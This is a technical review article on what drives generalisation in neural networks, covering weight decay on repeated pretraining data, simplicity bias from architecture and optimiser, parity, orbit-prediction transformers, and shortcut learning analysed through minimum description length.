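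*Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) surveys recent theories, including a proof of delayed generalisation in ridge regression and Musat's (2025) description of grokking as a slow search for the smallest-norm solution among those with zero training loss. Choosing the minimum-norm solution also produced the second descent in Belkin and colleagues' random-feature experiments, but weight decay takes a long time to reach that solution. All these results come from small artificial tasks in which a compact rule exists and few solutions lie between the rule and memorisation. Varma and colleagues expect language models to contain many circuits that vary widely in speed and efficiency, so there may be no single sharp transition.

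### Language models that see each text once

Most large language models have been trained on each text only once. Every token is then new to the model, so its training loss is close to its loss on held-out text, and there is little overfitting for a penalty to correct. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in masked words instead of predicting the next one. They found little benefit from weight decay over a single pass (one epoch), though it kept the weights from growing too large for low-precision arithmetic.

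The evidence for ordinary language models is mixed. Han and colleagues varied the strength of weight decay and kept the other settings fixed. With 20 training tokens per parameter, validation loss was lowest with a decay of 0.5 for models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters in one family, 0.6 for a 1-billion-parameter model in another, and 1.0 for a 4-billion-parameter model. With 140 tokens per parameter, the usual 0.1 did better than 0.3 or 1.0.

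*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) instead found that stronger decay raised the loss at every computing budget when the data were fresh. Its experiments also used the same learning rate for all strengths of decay. The averaging time depends on the learning rate, and the effect of that time presumably depends on the length of the run, so a decay of 0.5 may not be equivalent in the two studies. That may explain the disagreement, but neither study settles it.

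### Repeated data

Single-pass training depends on an ample supply of text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) estimate that web text grows by 3% a year, while the computing power spent on training language models grows fourfold. They studied how best to train when data are limited but computing power is not, by training models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens.

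With standard settings, training for too many epochs or using too many parameters raised the validation loss. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after the number of epochs and the learning rate were tuned. Weight decay was then tuned as well.

| Parameters | Best decay | Epochs | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 16 | 0.003 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 16 | 0.003 |
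| 600 million | 3.2 | 8 | 0.001 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 8 | 0.001 |

With these settings, the loss fell steadily as the models grew. The best weight decay for the two largest models was more than 30 times the usual 0.1. At the peak learning rate, the averaging times in the table are only about 200 to 420 steps. Kim and colleagues point out that theory predicts this steady improvement. In regression with more parameters than examples, a well-chosen penalty removes the peak of double descent, so adding parameters no longer does harm.

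Averaging the predictions of many models trained from different random starts lowered the best weight decay. Each model could overfit more, presumably because averaging cancels some of the noise that decay would otherwise have to suppress.

Lovelace and colleagues measured the effect of decay on overfitting directly. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion distinct tokens, for up to 16 epochs. The simplest formula they fitted to the validation loss is

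loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P × R × N/U,

where N is the number of parameters, D the total number of tokens processed, U the number of distinct tokens and R the number of repeats after the first pass. The first three terms describe training on fresh data. The last is the cost of repetition, and the overfitting coefficient P sets its size. They fitted the formula separately for each strength of decay. The table applies their fits to a model with 250 million parameters that processes 1.6 billion tokens, either all fresh or as 16 passes through 100 million.

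| Decay | Overfitting coefficient P | Loss, fresh tokens | Loss, 16 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0231 | 3.07 | 3.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.0129 | 3.08 | 3.56 |
| 1.0 | 0.0071 | 3.16 | 3.42 |
| 3.0 | 0.0008 | 3.63 | 3.66 |

Raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cuts the coefficient by about 70%. This raises the loss by 0.09 nats on fresh data and lowers it by 0.52 nats on repeated data. A decay of 3.0 nearly eliminates overfitting, but it raises the loss on fresh data so much that it does worse than 1.0 on both fresh and repeated data.

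To check their predictions, they trained new models in the configurations that a more detailed version of the formula recommended. With 250 million distinct tokens and their largest budget for that amount of data, the best configuration with a weight decay of 0.1 reached a perplexity of 23.13, and the best with 1.0 reached 20.34. Perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that would be as hard to predict, so lower is better. The gap was narrower at smaller budgets. Their largest sweep stops at a billion parameters, so the exact values may not carry over to the largest current models.

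Other studies agree on the direction. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) reports that a decay of 0.1 didn't prevent overfitting in ordinary language models trained for many epochs, and that 0.3 and 0.5 did progressively better. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, tuned models trained with Muon in 110 combinations of model size, data and epochs. They found that the best decay is roughly proportional to

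(distinct tokens)^−0.87 × (parameters)^0.40 × (epochs)^0.66.

Doubling the distinct data thus nearly halves the best decay, while doubling the number of epochs raises it by 58%.

This formula helps reconcile two findings that seem to conflict. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, larger models needed more decay, but *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that repeating data calls for much higher decay especially in small models, as high as 1.6 for one with 30 million parameters. That study scales the amount of data in proportion to model size, so its small models also have the least data. According to Baron and colleagues' exponents, the shortage of data should raise the decay needed by more than the smaller number of parameters lowers it.

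Overfitting on repeated data has remedies other than high decay. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) tuned the batch size, the number of text sequences in each training step, for models with up to 1.5 billion parameters trained on a billion distinct tokens. Small batches gave noisier gradients and less overfitting. With 64 sequences per batch, a decay of 0.3 was best after one epoch and remained best until the loss stopped improving. Tuning the decay mattered more with large batches or scarcer data. Min also found that extending decay to the embeddings, the weights that represent individual tokens, lowered the loss from 2.971 to 2.951. The very high values in Kim and colleagues' table are therefore specific to their training set-up and small dataset, and wouldn't be a sensible default elsewhere.

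### Fine-tuning

Developers rarely use a language model straight after its first round of training (pretraining), so its pretraining loss isn't the final measure of quality. Han and colleagues fine-tuned their pretrained models on twelve tasks, including mathematical and medical reasoning, common sense and safety. The models with the best average results on the six reasoning tasks had been pretrained with a weight decay of 1.0 at 20 tokens per parameter, and 0.3 at 140. For all but the 4-billion-parameter model, these values were higher than those that gave the lowest pretraining loss, so some models that predicted text slightly worse learned new tasks better.

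Models trained with stronger decay had overfitted their training data less, and a simple linear classifier could separate categories more easily using their internal features. The researchers suggest that these differences helped make the models more adaptable, but the evidence is a set of correlations across models, so it doesn't establish which difference was responsible. They also tested only a few decay strengths on the larger models.

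Decay during fine-tuning appears to do much less. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that adjusting the decay had a minimal and noisy effect on the loss, and cites a similar finding by Kim and colleagues for continued training on scarce data. The averaging time may explain this. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay of 0.1, it is a million steps, so decay shrinks the weights by only 0.1% over a fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps. Stronger decay would pull the weights towards zero, and so away from what the model learned in pretraining.

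### Signs of too much decay

Too little weight decay on repeated data leads to overfitting, while too much makes the model underfit, so training and validation loss are both high. In ridge regression, the strong direction keeps 91% of its weight at λ = 10 but only 9% at λ = 1,000, where the penalty is removing signal along with noise.

The runs in the grokking sweep that fitted the training data and later lost the fit are an extreme example of the damage strong weight decay can do. In language models the damage is more gradual. In Lovelace and colleagues' fits, the loss that would remain with unlimited data and parameters (E) rises from 1.84 nats at a decay of 0.1 to 2.79 at 3.0. Han and colleagues found that a decay of 10 could substantially worsen pretraining loss.

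A model can have a good average loss even if weight decay has damaged weak directions, because those directions may matter only for a few classes of input. A decay value tuned on held-out data from the training distribution may also be wrong for data from a different source. If the model will be fine-tuned, a slightly higher pretraining loss doesn't prove that the decay was too strong. In Han and colleagues' experiments with 140 tokens per parameter, a decay of 0.3 gave a higher validation loss than 0.1 but a better model after fine-tuning.

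## Preferences for simple functions that come from architecture and optimiser

Weight decay can't fully explain why networks generalise, because many generalise without any weight penalty. The same networks can memorise random labels, so they can represent functions that fit the training data and fail everywhere else. Suppose a network takes seven yes/no values as input, which gives 128 possible inputs, and returns a yes/no answer. If it trains on 64 of them, 2^64 functions (about 18 billion billion) match all the training answers, and between them they give every possible combination of answers on the other 64. A learner that picked one of these functions at random would be right about half the time on new inputs. Networks often do far better, so something besides fit must favour some of these functions over others. It could be the architecture together with the distribution of the starting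 weights, or the optimiser.

### Random weights favour simple functions

The parameter-function map takes each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes. Many settings give the same function, but some functions have far more settings than others. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) measured this imbalance for functions of seven yes/no inputs. Their network, with two hidden layers of 40 units, fit all of 1,000 randomly chosen functions, so it was large enough to represent complicated ones. They drew its weights at random 100 million times and recorded which function each draw produced.

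There are 2^128 such functions, or about 3.4 × 10^38. If all of them were equally likely, 100 million draws would almost certainly never produce the same function twice. In fact some functions appeared again and again, and these were mostly simple. To measure complexity, the researchers wrote each function as a string of 128 answers and computed its Lempel-Ziv complexity, which roughly counts the new patterns that appear as one reads through the string. The highest probability they found at each level of complexity fell exponentially:

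P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

Here K(f) is the complexity of the function f, and a and b are constants estimated at about 0.38 and 0. Each additional 10 units of complexity therefore divides the limit by about 14.

The formula resembles the coding theorem, a result about random programs. As in the proof of the Occam bound, coin tosses produce a given k-bit program with probability 2^(−k), whatever bits follow it, so outputs with short programs are common. Similarly, a simple function may leave most of a network's weights free to vary. Valle Pérez and colleagues say that their version of the theorem is not yet fully rigorous.

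They then trained the network on half of the inputs and compared it with a learner that picks at random among the functions that fit. When the target function was simple, the network found simpler functions than the random learner did and made fewer errors on the other half. When the target had nearly the maximum complexity, the network lost its advantage. This evidence is correlational, because the researchers couldn't weaken the preference for simplicity to see whether generalisation got worse. Some other property of the network might have been responsible for its advantage.

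### Weakening the preference

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Chris Mingard and colleagues varied a network's preference for simple functions by changing its starting weights. They used networks with ten layers of 40 units and replaced ReLU with tanh, an S-shaped activation function. The behaviour of a random tanh network depends on σ_w, the standard deviation of its starting weights. When σ_w is small, the network is in what physicists call the ordered regime, where similar inputs produce similar outputs. When σ_w is large, the network enters a chaotic regime, where each layer amplifies small differences between inputs and the preference for simple functions is weaker.

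With σ_w = 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times more likely than the average function. Yet after training, these networks did much worse on simple targets than networks with σ_w = 1, because complex functions are so numerous. The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If the probability of each function halves with each bit, the two effects cancel, and a random draw is equally likely to land at any level of complexity. The result changes if the preference is slightly weaker, with P(f) proportional to 2^(−0.9K) for a function of complexity K. A function of 100 bits is then 2^72 times less likely than one of 20 bits, but there are 2^80 times as many 100-bit functions, so a random draw is 256 times more likely to give one. Each simple function can therefore be more likely than any complex one, even though the network usually produces a complex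 one. The effects nearly cancelled with σ_w = 1, but with σ_w = 8 random draws overwhelmingly gave complex functions, and training didn't overcome this.

In another experiment, Mingard and colleagues discarded every learned function above a chosen level of complexity. When this limit was below the target's complexity, the learners usually couldn't fit the data. As the limit rose above the target's complexity, the random learner's error grew in proportion, while the σ_w = 1 network's error hardly changed. This supports Wilson's argument that a model class doesn't need a size limit if the learner has a suitable soft preference.

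They also tried to predict the results of training without doing any. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a function after seeing the data is proportional to its prior probability times the likelihood, the probability that the function would produce those data. Grouping functions by complexity gives

P(K | data) ∝ P(K) × (1 − ε(K))^m,

where P(K) is the probability that random weights give a function of complexity K, m is the number of training examples, and ε(K) is the error rate of the most accurate functions at that complexity. The second factor, as in the proof of the Occam bound, is the chance that such a function fits all m examples. The first factor depends on the architecture and starting weights, the second on the target and the amount of data, and neither on the optimiser.

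The researchers compared this prediction with 1,000 training runs per setting. The prediction matched the main features of the distribution of learned complexities for three targets, several training-set sizes and both values of σ_w. They couldn't calculate the likelihood for images, but raising σ_w or adding layers in the chaotic regime increased the error on MNIST and CIFAR-10. When they gave a quarter or half of the MNIST images wrong labels, which makes the target more complex, networks with a stronger preference for simple functions had a smaller advantage.

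### Are the experiments too small?

*Nature Communications* published the reviewers' reports and the researchers' replies in a *Peer Review File*. One reviewer called a ten-layer network with seven inputs "extremely unrealistic" and said that the paper's title should restrict its claim to such networks. The researchers compared their network to the Ising model, which physicists use to study magnetism even though it leaves out most details of real magnets. Their network can represent all 2^128 functions and can overfit, so the fact that it doesn't still needs explaining. They also reported similar results from calculations for infinitely wide networks. This first reply did not persuade the reviewer, and the researchers then added an experiment with 128 inputs and found similar behaviour. Two other reviewers recommended publication, one of them after asking what the paper added to existing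 theory about infinitely wide networks.

The reply is a good explanation of why a network that can memorise ever generalises. It is much weaker evidence about large language models. Mingard and colleagues themselves think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from preferences that the optimiser introduces, beyond the simplicity preference of random networks.

### What the optimiser adds

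If the preference for simple functions comes mostly from the architecture, gradient descent should generalise about as well as drawing weights at random until a network fits the training data. Chiang and colleagues tested this random search in 2022 under the name Guess & Check. According to Scherlis and Belrose, it generalised much like gradient descent on the very simple tasks tested. A 2021 study by Mingard and colleagues had found that stochastic gradient descent reaches particular functions with roughly the same probabilities as random sampling for many datasets and architectures.

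The strongest version of this idea is that training samples weights exactly according to Bayes' rule, so that a solution's probability depends only on its fit and its share of the starting distribution. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks. Around a minimum, gradient descent pulls the weights together much faster along steep directions than along gentle ones, which distorts the relative probabilities of solutions. Random noise in training could correct this if it were equally strong in every direction, but in practice it is stronger in the steep ones. Scherlis and Belrose defend a weaker version, in which the relative probabilities of separate low-loss regions follow Bayes' rule but those of solutions within a region do not.

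Their evidence includes an image network trained to do badly on a set of "poison" examples while still fitting the ordinary training data. For much of training, this network occupied a larger region of weight space than a normal network. Its region became the smaller one at about 30,000 steps, when its loss on the poison set diverged strongly from its loss on ordinary held-out images. The hypothesis predicts this result, but the experiment compares the sizes of the two regions and doesn't establish how often training would reach each of them.

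The optimiser also affects the order in which a network learns. In the regression example from the discussion of weight decay, each step of gradient descent on half the squared error multiplies the remaining error in a direction by 1 − ηd², where η is the learning rate and d² measures how strongly the inputs vary in that direction. If η is 0.005, the error in a direction with d² = 100 halves at every step, so 0.1% of it remains after ten steps, compared with 95% in a direction with d² = 1. In neural networks, the directions learned fastest tend to be low-frequency functions, whose output changes slowly as the input changes. Networks therefore tend to learn broad trends before sharp details, which is called spectral bias.

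Gradient descent also tends to find simple statistical relationships first. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) cites a 2019 finding by Nakkiran and colleagues that networks first learn a roughly linear function and retain it as they learn more complicated ones. This order suits some targets particularly well, such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ with inputs of +1 or −1. The first input is correlated with the answer by itself, so gradient descent can find it. This makes it easier to find the product of the first two inputs, and then the product of all three. Abbe and colleagues showed that a "staircase" of this kind is necessary, and nearly sufficient, for stochastic gradient descent to learn functions of a few inputs with a shallow network.

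Spectral bias depends on the architecture and the data as well as the optimiser. Gradient descent learns strong directions first, but the architecture and the data determine which directions are strong. This order has less influence on the final function if training continues until the weak directions fit too. It matters most when training stops early or when the data leave some directions undetermined.

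### Tasks that don't suit ReLU networks

If the preference comes largely from the architecture, changing the architecture should change it. In 2025, Teney, Jiang and colleagues tested this in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* by learning the activation function from data. They represented the function as about 50 points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a small network with a fixed activation function, and an outer loop adjusted the function to improve results on held-out data. Each round used new starting weights and a new split of the data, so that the function would also be useful in later training runs. They measured a network's complexity by how much its output rose and fell along straight lines between training examples.

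In image classification, the learned activation functions were hardly better than ReLU. When the search started from ReLU, it arrived at a function very similar to GELU, which is already common. Years of trial and error on image tasks seem to have led researchers to a function that suits those tasks. But when the same networks had to output a digit's value as a number instead of choosing among ten classes, ReLU did clearly worse than the learned functions, and the more complex networks were more accurate.

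The results were similar for tables of data, where a small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. Across 16 such datasets, ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, and learned activation functions closed the gap. The best level of complexity varied between datasets. On modular addition, networks with learned functions converged about ten times faster, and the long delay of grokking essentially disappeared. This is consistent with the circuit-efficiency account, which requires learning the general rule to be slower than memorising. A suitable activation function may remove that condition.

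Teney and colleagues also made random changes to the weights of their trained networks. On one tabular dataset, these changes produced much more complex functions in the most accurate network than in the ReLU network. The researchers conclude that the preference for simplicity comes from the choice of architecture and is not an inevitable result of gradient descent. The evidence for this is good, but the learned activation functions affected more than complexity, since networks with equal complexity scores but different activation functions had different accuracies on one image dataset. The outer loop also used information about each task that ReLU's designers lacked, so the comparison shows that better preferences exist but not that anyone could choose them in advance.

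Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, studied CLIP, a family of larger models that match images with text. They made the ReLU functions in one model smoother, which raised its sensitivity to coarse image features relative to fine detail from 1.59 to 2.42. The measure used by Teney and colleagues barely changed, so it may be too crude for large models. The best strength of simplicity preference varied even within image classification. After fine-tuning, a stronger preference went with better accuracy on OOD images, while a weaker one went with better resistance to adversarial attacks, which are tiny image changes calculated here from the model itself to cause mistakes.

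### Parity

Parity is a harder test, because gradient descent has trouble finding the rule even though it is very short. The input is a string of d bits, and the answer depends on whether an odd number of 1s occur in certain positions, which the learner isn't told. If d is 16 and eight positions matter, there are 12,870 possible sets of positions, so specifying the right one takes 14 bits. Two different parity rules disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets. After 20 examples, the expected number of wrong sets left is about 0.01. Someone who knows that the rule is a parity can treat each example as a linear equation and solve for the positions by Gaussian elimination.

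Parity is hard for a network to learn because a partly correct rule does no better than chance. A rule that uses seven of the eight correct positions is right half the time, the same as one that uses none. No single bit is correlated with the answer, and neither is any incomplete combination of the relevant bits, so parity has no staircase. The gradient is an average over examples, and these averages contain almost no information about which positions matter. Kearns proved that any learner restricted to such averages needs exponentially many of them to learn the hardest parities.

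Paren trained plain fully connected networks and small transformers on this task. With 8,000 examples, both reliably learned parity for d = 16, although the examples covered only about an eighth of the 65,536 possible inputs. The networks could have memorised the examples instead, so their preferences did favour the rule. But they had hundreds of times more examples than elimination needs. With ten times as much data, the plain network could learn parity for d = 22.

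The transformers' results were stranger. The table gives their accuracy for d = 18, first after 10,000 training steps regardless of the amount of data, then after about 320 passes through the data.

| Training examples | Train / test, 10,000 steps | Train / test, 320 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% / 53.7% | 81.7% / 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% / 75.7% | 86.7% / 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% / 54.9% | 79.2% / 61.0% |
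| 80,000 | 50.6% / 50.1% | 100% / 100% |

With a fixed number of steps, the transformer did worse when trained on 80,000 examples than on 8,000 because it couldn't fit the larger training set. Training for ten times as many steps solved the problem completely. The short rule fit both datasets, and the larger one provided at least as much evidence for it, so the failure came from optimisation.

Transformers also did better than the plain networks with wrong labels, but worse with longer parities. It's hard to attribute this to the architecture alone, because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and trained with weight decay and other regularisation that the plain networks lacked.

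### Planetary orbits

Parity is an artificial puzzle, but a similar problem can arise with a law of nature. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits accurately, even in systems that were not in its training data. Newton's law of gravity is a short rule that accounts for all these orbits, so one might expect a preference for simplicity to lead the transformer to learn it.

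To find out, the researchers fine-tuned the model on a small dataset that gave the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. A model that already relied on Newton's law should have needed few examples to predict the other forces, but this model predicted them poorly. When the researchers searched for a formula that described its predictions, they got a nonsensical law of gravity that changed with the data they used. In a more general test, they fitted the model to many small artificial datasets and checked whether it gave related answers for planets in similar physical states. It did this much less than a learner with direct access to those states. They conclude that the model had learned a collection of heuristics for particular tasks.

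Fine-tuning is an indirect test, since a model could use a law to predict positions without being able to apply it to a new kind of question. Vafa and colleagues chose the test because people use such models mainly by adapting them to new tasks. But predicting orbits doesn't require Newton's law, because Kepler's ellipses are also simple and fit the orbits without involving forces.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to the model's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token with random starting weights, so before training, the tokens for neighbouring positions were no more alike than those for distant ones. After training on 20 billion tokens, the best linear readout of position from the token weights accounted for 86% of the variation, but the fine detail was still badly scrambled.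 Without accurate positions, a network can't calculate distances, and so can't calculate gravity. In the paper's smaller experiments on sine waves, learning an equally good map took about 2.2 times as much data when the number of bins doubled.

Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs so that small prediction errors wouldn't build up. They report that a transformer that could look back over a long stretch of the orbit then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they restricted it to the most recent positions, it formed representations of Newtonian forces instead. Two successive positions are enough to calculate the next one from Newton's law, but far too few to determine an ellipse by curve fitting alone. The length of the context window thus determined which of two simple rules the network learned. Liu and colleagues chose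 that length knowing which law they were looking for, which someone studying an unknown law couldn't do.

### Short to describe and easy to learn

These cases require distinguishing rules that are short to describe from rules that are easy for a given network to learn. A linear rule with 1,000 arbitrary 16-bit coefficients takes 16,000 bits to describe, but gradient descent can learn it readily from a few thousand suitable examples. The parity of 20 bits chosen from 40 takes only about 37 bits to describe, but gradient descent would need an impractical number of steps to learn it.

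The experiments with random weights found a preference for functions with low Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is not the same as a preference for every function that a short program can compute. Lempel-Ziv complexity detects repeated patterns in a table of answers but can miss other regularities, such as those in the digits of π. Paren expects the various measures of simplicity to agree closely except on carefully constructed functions. The orbit experiment suggests that they can also differ when an ordinary design choice, such as how to encode a position, makes a short rule hard to learn.

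The Occam bound depends on description length, so a parity rule, which has a short description, gets a strong guarantee once a learner has found it. Whether training finds the rule depends on the architecture, the optimiser, the encoding of the inputs and the number of steps. Teney and colleagues say that predicting before training whether an architecture suits a dataset would be extremely useful, but leave this as an open problem.

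## When the simplest rule that fits is a shortcut

Training can miss a short rule that fits the data, as with parity and planetary orbits. It can also find a short rule that fits but isn't the one the designers wanted. Suppose a model has to sort photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds usually appear in front of water, so the model can get most answers right from the background, which is easier to recognise than the shape of a beak. A model that relies on the background will probably misclassify a duck in a field.

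### What counts as a shortcut

A shortcut is a rule that fits the training data, is simpler than the intended rule, and fails where the two give different answers. Yang and colleagues, whose paper on recursive language models supplied the statement of the Occam bound above, define it exactly for a perfect fit. If f is the intended rule, then r is a shortcut when

r(x) = f(x) for every training input x, and k(r) < k(f),

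where k is the description length in bits.

Their simplest example uses strings of 0s and 1s. The correct answer is "yes" if the string consists of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s, written 0ⁿ1ⁿ, and "no" otherwise. If the training set contains every string of up to four digits, the only "yes" cases are 01 and 0011. A lookup rule that lists these two strings fits all the training data, but it gives the wrong answer for 000111 and for every longer string of this form.

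Suppose the general rule takes 60 bits to describe, and the lookup rule takes one bit for each digit it lists, six bits in total. After 10,000 random draws from the training strings, with δ = 0.05, the Occam bound limits the error of the general rule to 0.45% and the error of the lookup rule to 0.07%. Both guarantees are correct, because the source never produces a string longer than four digits. As in the earlier example of adding long numbers, the bound doesn't depend on which rule is intended, and here the shortcut has the tighter bound because it is shorter. Even a test on randomly chosen longer strings could miss the problem, since only one six-digit string in 64 has the form 0ⁿ1ⁿ.

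Training on long enough strings would change which rule is shorter. Listing all the "yes" strings of up to 14 digits takes 56 bits, still less than the other rule's 60, but listing those of up to 16 digits takes 72.

This definition is too strict for the bird photographs. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds by placing photographed birds on new backgrounds. Of its 4,795 training images, 56 show waterbirds on land. A rule that uses only the background gets those 56 wrong, so it doesn't fit perfectly, and one has to weigh its mistakes against its short description.

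Researchers haven't agreed on a general definition of a shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) lists several candidates. One defines it as a feature whose correlation with the label isn't causal, so the correlation may vanish when the process that generates the data changes. Another, based on robustness, defines it as a feature that an adversary can easily disturb. The paper's own approach is to treat "shortcut" as a comparison between two features, which can be tested on examples where they point to different answers. That seems the most useful approach in practice, because a feature can't be identified as the wrong one to use by looking at it alone, and the background, for example, would be the right feature if the task were to recognise lakes.

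### Networks that use only the simplest feature

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) showed how strong the preference for a simple feature can be. The paper measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as the feature allows. A linear feature needs one piece, because the two classes lie on opposite sides of zero. In a 5-slab feature, the classes occupy five alternating bands, so the boundary needs four pieces.

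One of their datasets had one linear feature and 49 5-slab features, each of which was enough to determine the label. To find out which features a trained network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the test examples. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the network to guessing. Shuffling all the slab features at once had no effect, even on the network's confidence. The same was true with 249 slab features. When they removed the linear feature, the same networks learned to classify perfectly from the slabs with the same number of examples, so the networks had been large enough and had enough data to use the slabs.

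The same behaviour occurred with images. Each picture had a handwritten 0 or 1 at the top and a photograph of a car or a truck below it, and each digit always appeared with the same type of vehicle. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

In these experiments, the simple feature was as reliable as the others, so relying on it didn't reduce accuracy on the training distribution. Shah and colleagues then made the linear feature noisy, which limited its accuracy to 95%, while the slab features (now with seven bands) remained perfectly predictive. The networks still used only the linear feature. Their test accuracy was about 95%, and a search over learning rates, batch sizes, momentum and weight decay didn't improve it. A preference for simplicity can therefore reduce accuracy even on new data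 from the training distribution.

Averaging several independently trained networks didn't solve the problem, because they all relied on the same simple feature. Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to cause mistakes, didn't make the networks use the slabs either. Shah and colleagues point out that this reliance on the simple feature could also defeat methods that use a model's outputs to detect changes in its inputs, because the outputs stay the same when only the complex features change.

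They conjecture that such extreme behaviour is common outside their datasets. The features in these datasets are neatly separate and differ greatly in simplicity, which is seldom true of natural photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, explain that researchers used such semi-synthetic data because they had no general definition of a feature. Their paper defines features rigorously and establishes the effect for networks with one hidden layer.

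Later work also shows that the simplest feature isn't always harmful. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) added a misleading pixel to images of handwritten digits and varied its brightness. When the pixel was faint, stochastic gradient descent did better than Muon because it tends to learn the dominant feature, which was the digit. When the pixel was bright enough to dominate, Muon did better because it learns both features at once. In the CLIP experiments of Chang and colleagues, a stronger preference for simplicity went with better OOD accuracy, which is further evidence against equating "simple" with "shortcut".

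### The range of dataset sizes that favours a robust rule

The amount of data should also affect whether a learner takes a shortcut. Tom Marty and colleagues derive this using the MDL principle in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They assume that training examples come from a mixture of environments, such as photo collections from different places, and that the mixture may change in deployment.

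As in the two-part code described earlier, a rule's total cost is its own bits plus those for the N training labels. Part of the cost of an average label comes from randomness in the labels themselves and is the same for every rule. The rest is the excess, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and those the rule assigns. Leaving out the part that all rules share gives

total cost = model bits + N × excess bits per example.

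Each rule's penalty is a straight line when plotted against N. The line for a simple rule that makes many mistakes starts lower than the line for a complex, accurate rule, but rises faster. The ideal learner picks the rule with the lowest penalty at the given N.

Three invented rules could classify the bird photographs. A shortcut uses only the background, takes 100 bits to describe and has an excess of 0.30 bits per example. A robust rule uses the bird's features, takes 1,000 bits and has an excess of 0.05. An environment-specific rule takes 20,000 bits and has no excess. It might identify the photo collection from a camera's watermark, then use whatever relation between background and bird holds in that collection.

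| Training examples | Shortcut | Robust rule | Environment-specific rule | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | 1,050 | 20,000 | Shortcut |
| 10,000 | 3,100 | 1,500 | 20,000 | Robust |
| 100,000 | 30,100 | 6,000 | 20,000 | Robust |
| 1,000,000 | 300,100 | 51,000 | 20,000 | Environment-specific |

The robust rule takes 900 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves 0.25 bits per example, so it gives a shorter total description above 900/0.25 = 3,600 examples. The environment-specific rule takes 19,000 more bits than the robust rule and saves a further 0.05 bits per example, so it gives the shortest total above 19,000/0.05 = 380,000 examples. The learner therefore chooses the robust rule only when it has between 3,600 and 380,000 examples.

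At the lower edge, more data helps because each mistake the shortcut makes adds bits to its total, while the extra bits needed to describe the robust rule are counted only once. At the upper edge, more data hurts for the same reason. The environment-specific rule predicts the training distribution better than the robust rule, and with enough examples even a small advantage saves more bits than the longer description adds. The environment-specific rule also does best on new data from the same mixture of environments, so the learner hasn't overfitted. The rule fails when deployment includes a new collection with watermarks it doesn't cover.

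A held-out test on data from the old source would therefore favour the environment-specific rule, so the designer can't use it to detect that training has passed the upper edge. Marty and colleagues note the odd implication that limiting the training data can act as a form of regularisation. With a million examples in the invented case, discarding 700,000 would bring back the robust rule. In practice, nobody knows where the edges are, and discarding data also makes the robust rule harder to learn well.

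Multiplying the model bits by a penalty strength λ has a similar effect, because it raises both ends of the range by a factor of λ. With λ = 5, the range becomes 18,000 to 1.9 million examples, so a learner with a million examples now chooses the robust rule, but one with 10,000 chooses the shortcut again. A stronger preference for simplicity therefore makes complicated environment-specific rules less likely and shortcuts more likely.

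There may also be no range of dataset sizes in which the learner chooses the robust rule. For example, if the environment-specific rule took only 1,100 bits, the learner would switch to it directly from the shortcut at about 3,300 examples.

### The coloured-digit experiment

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits, where the task was to decide whether the digit was 5 or more. Each image belonged to one of two environments. In one, low digits were green and high digits were red, and in the other the colours were reversed. Some versions also had a watermark in the last column of pixels, drawn from a separate bank of random patterns for each environment.

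At the lower edge, the competing cues were colour and shape. Three quarters of the images came from one environment, so colour alone gave the right answer 75% of the time, and encoding the labels using colour alone took at least 0.81 bits per label. The digit's shape determined the label completely but was harder to learn.

At the upper edge, half the images came from each environment, so colour alone was useless. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels at random, which limited any rule based on shape to 85% accuracy. But the colours followed the labels after flipping, so a network that recognised the environment from the watermark could use colour to predict every label correctly. This required memorising 100 patterns.

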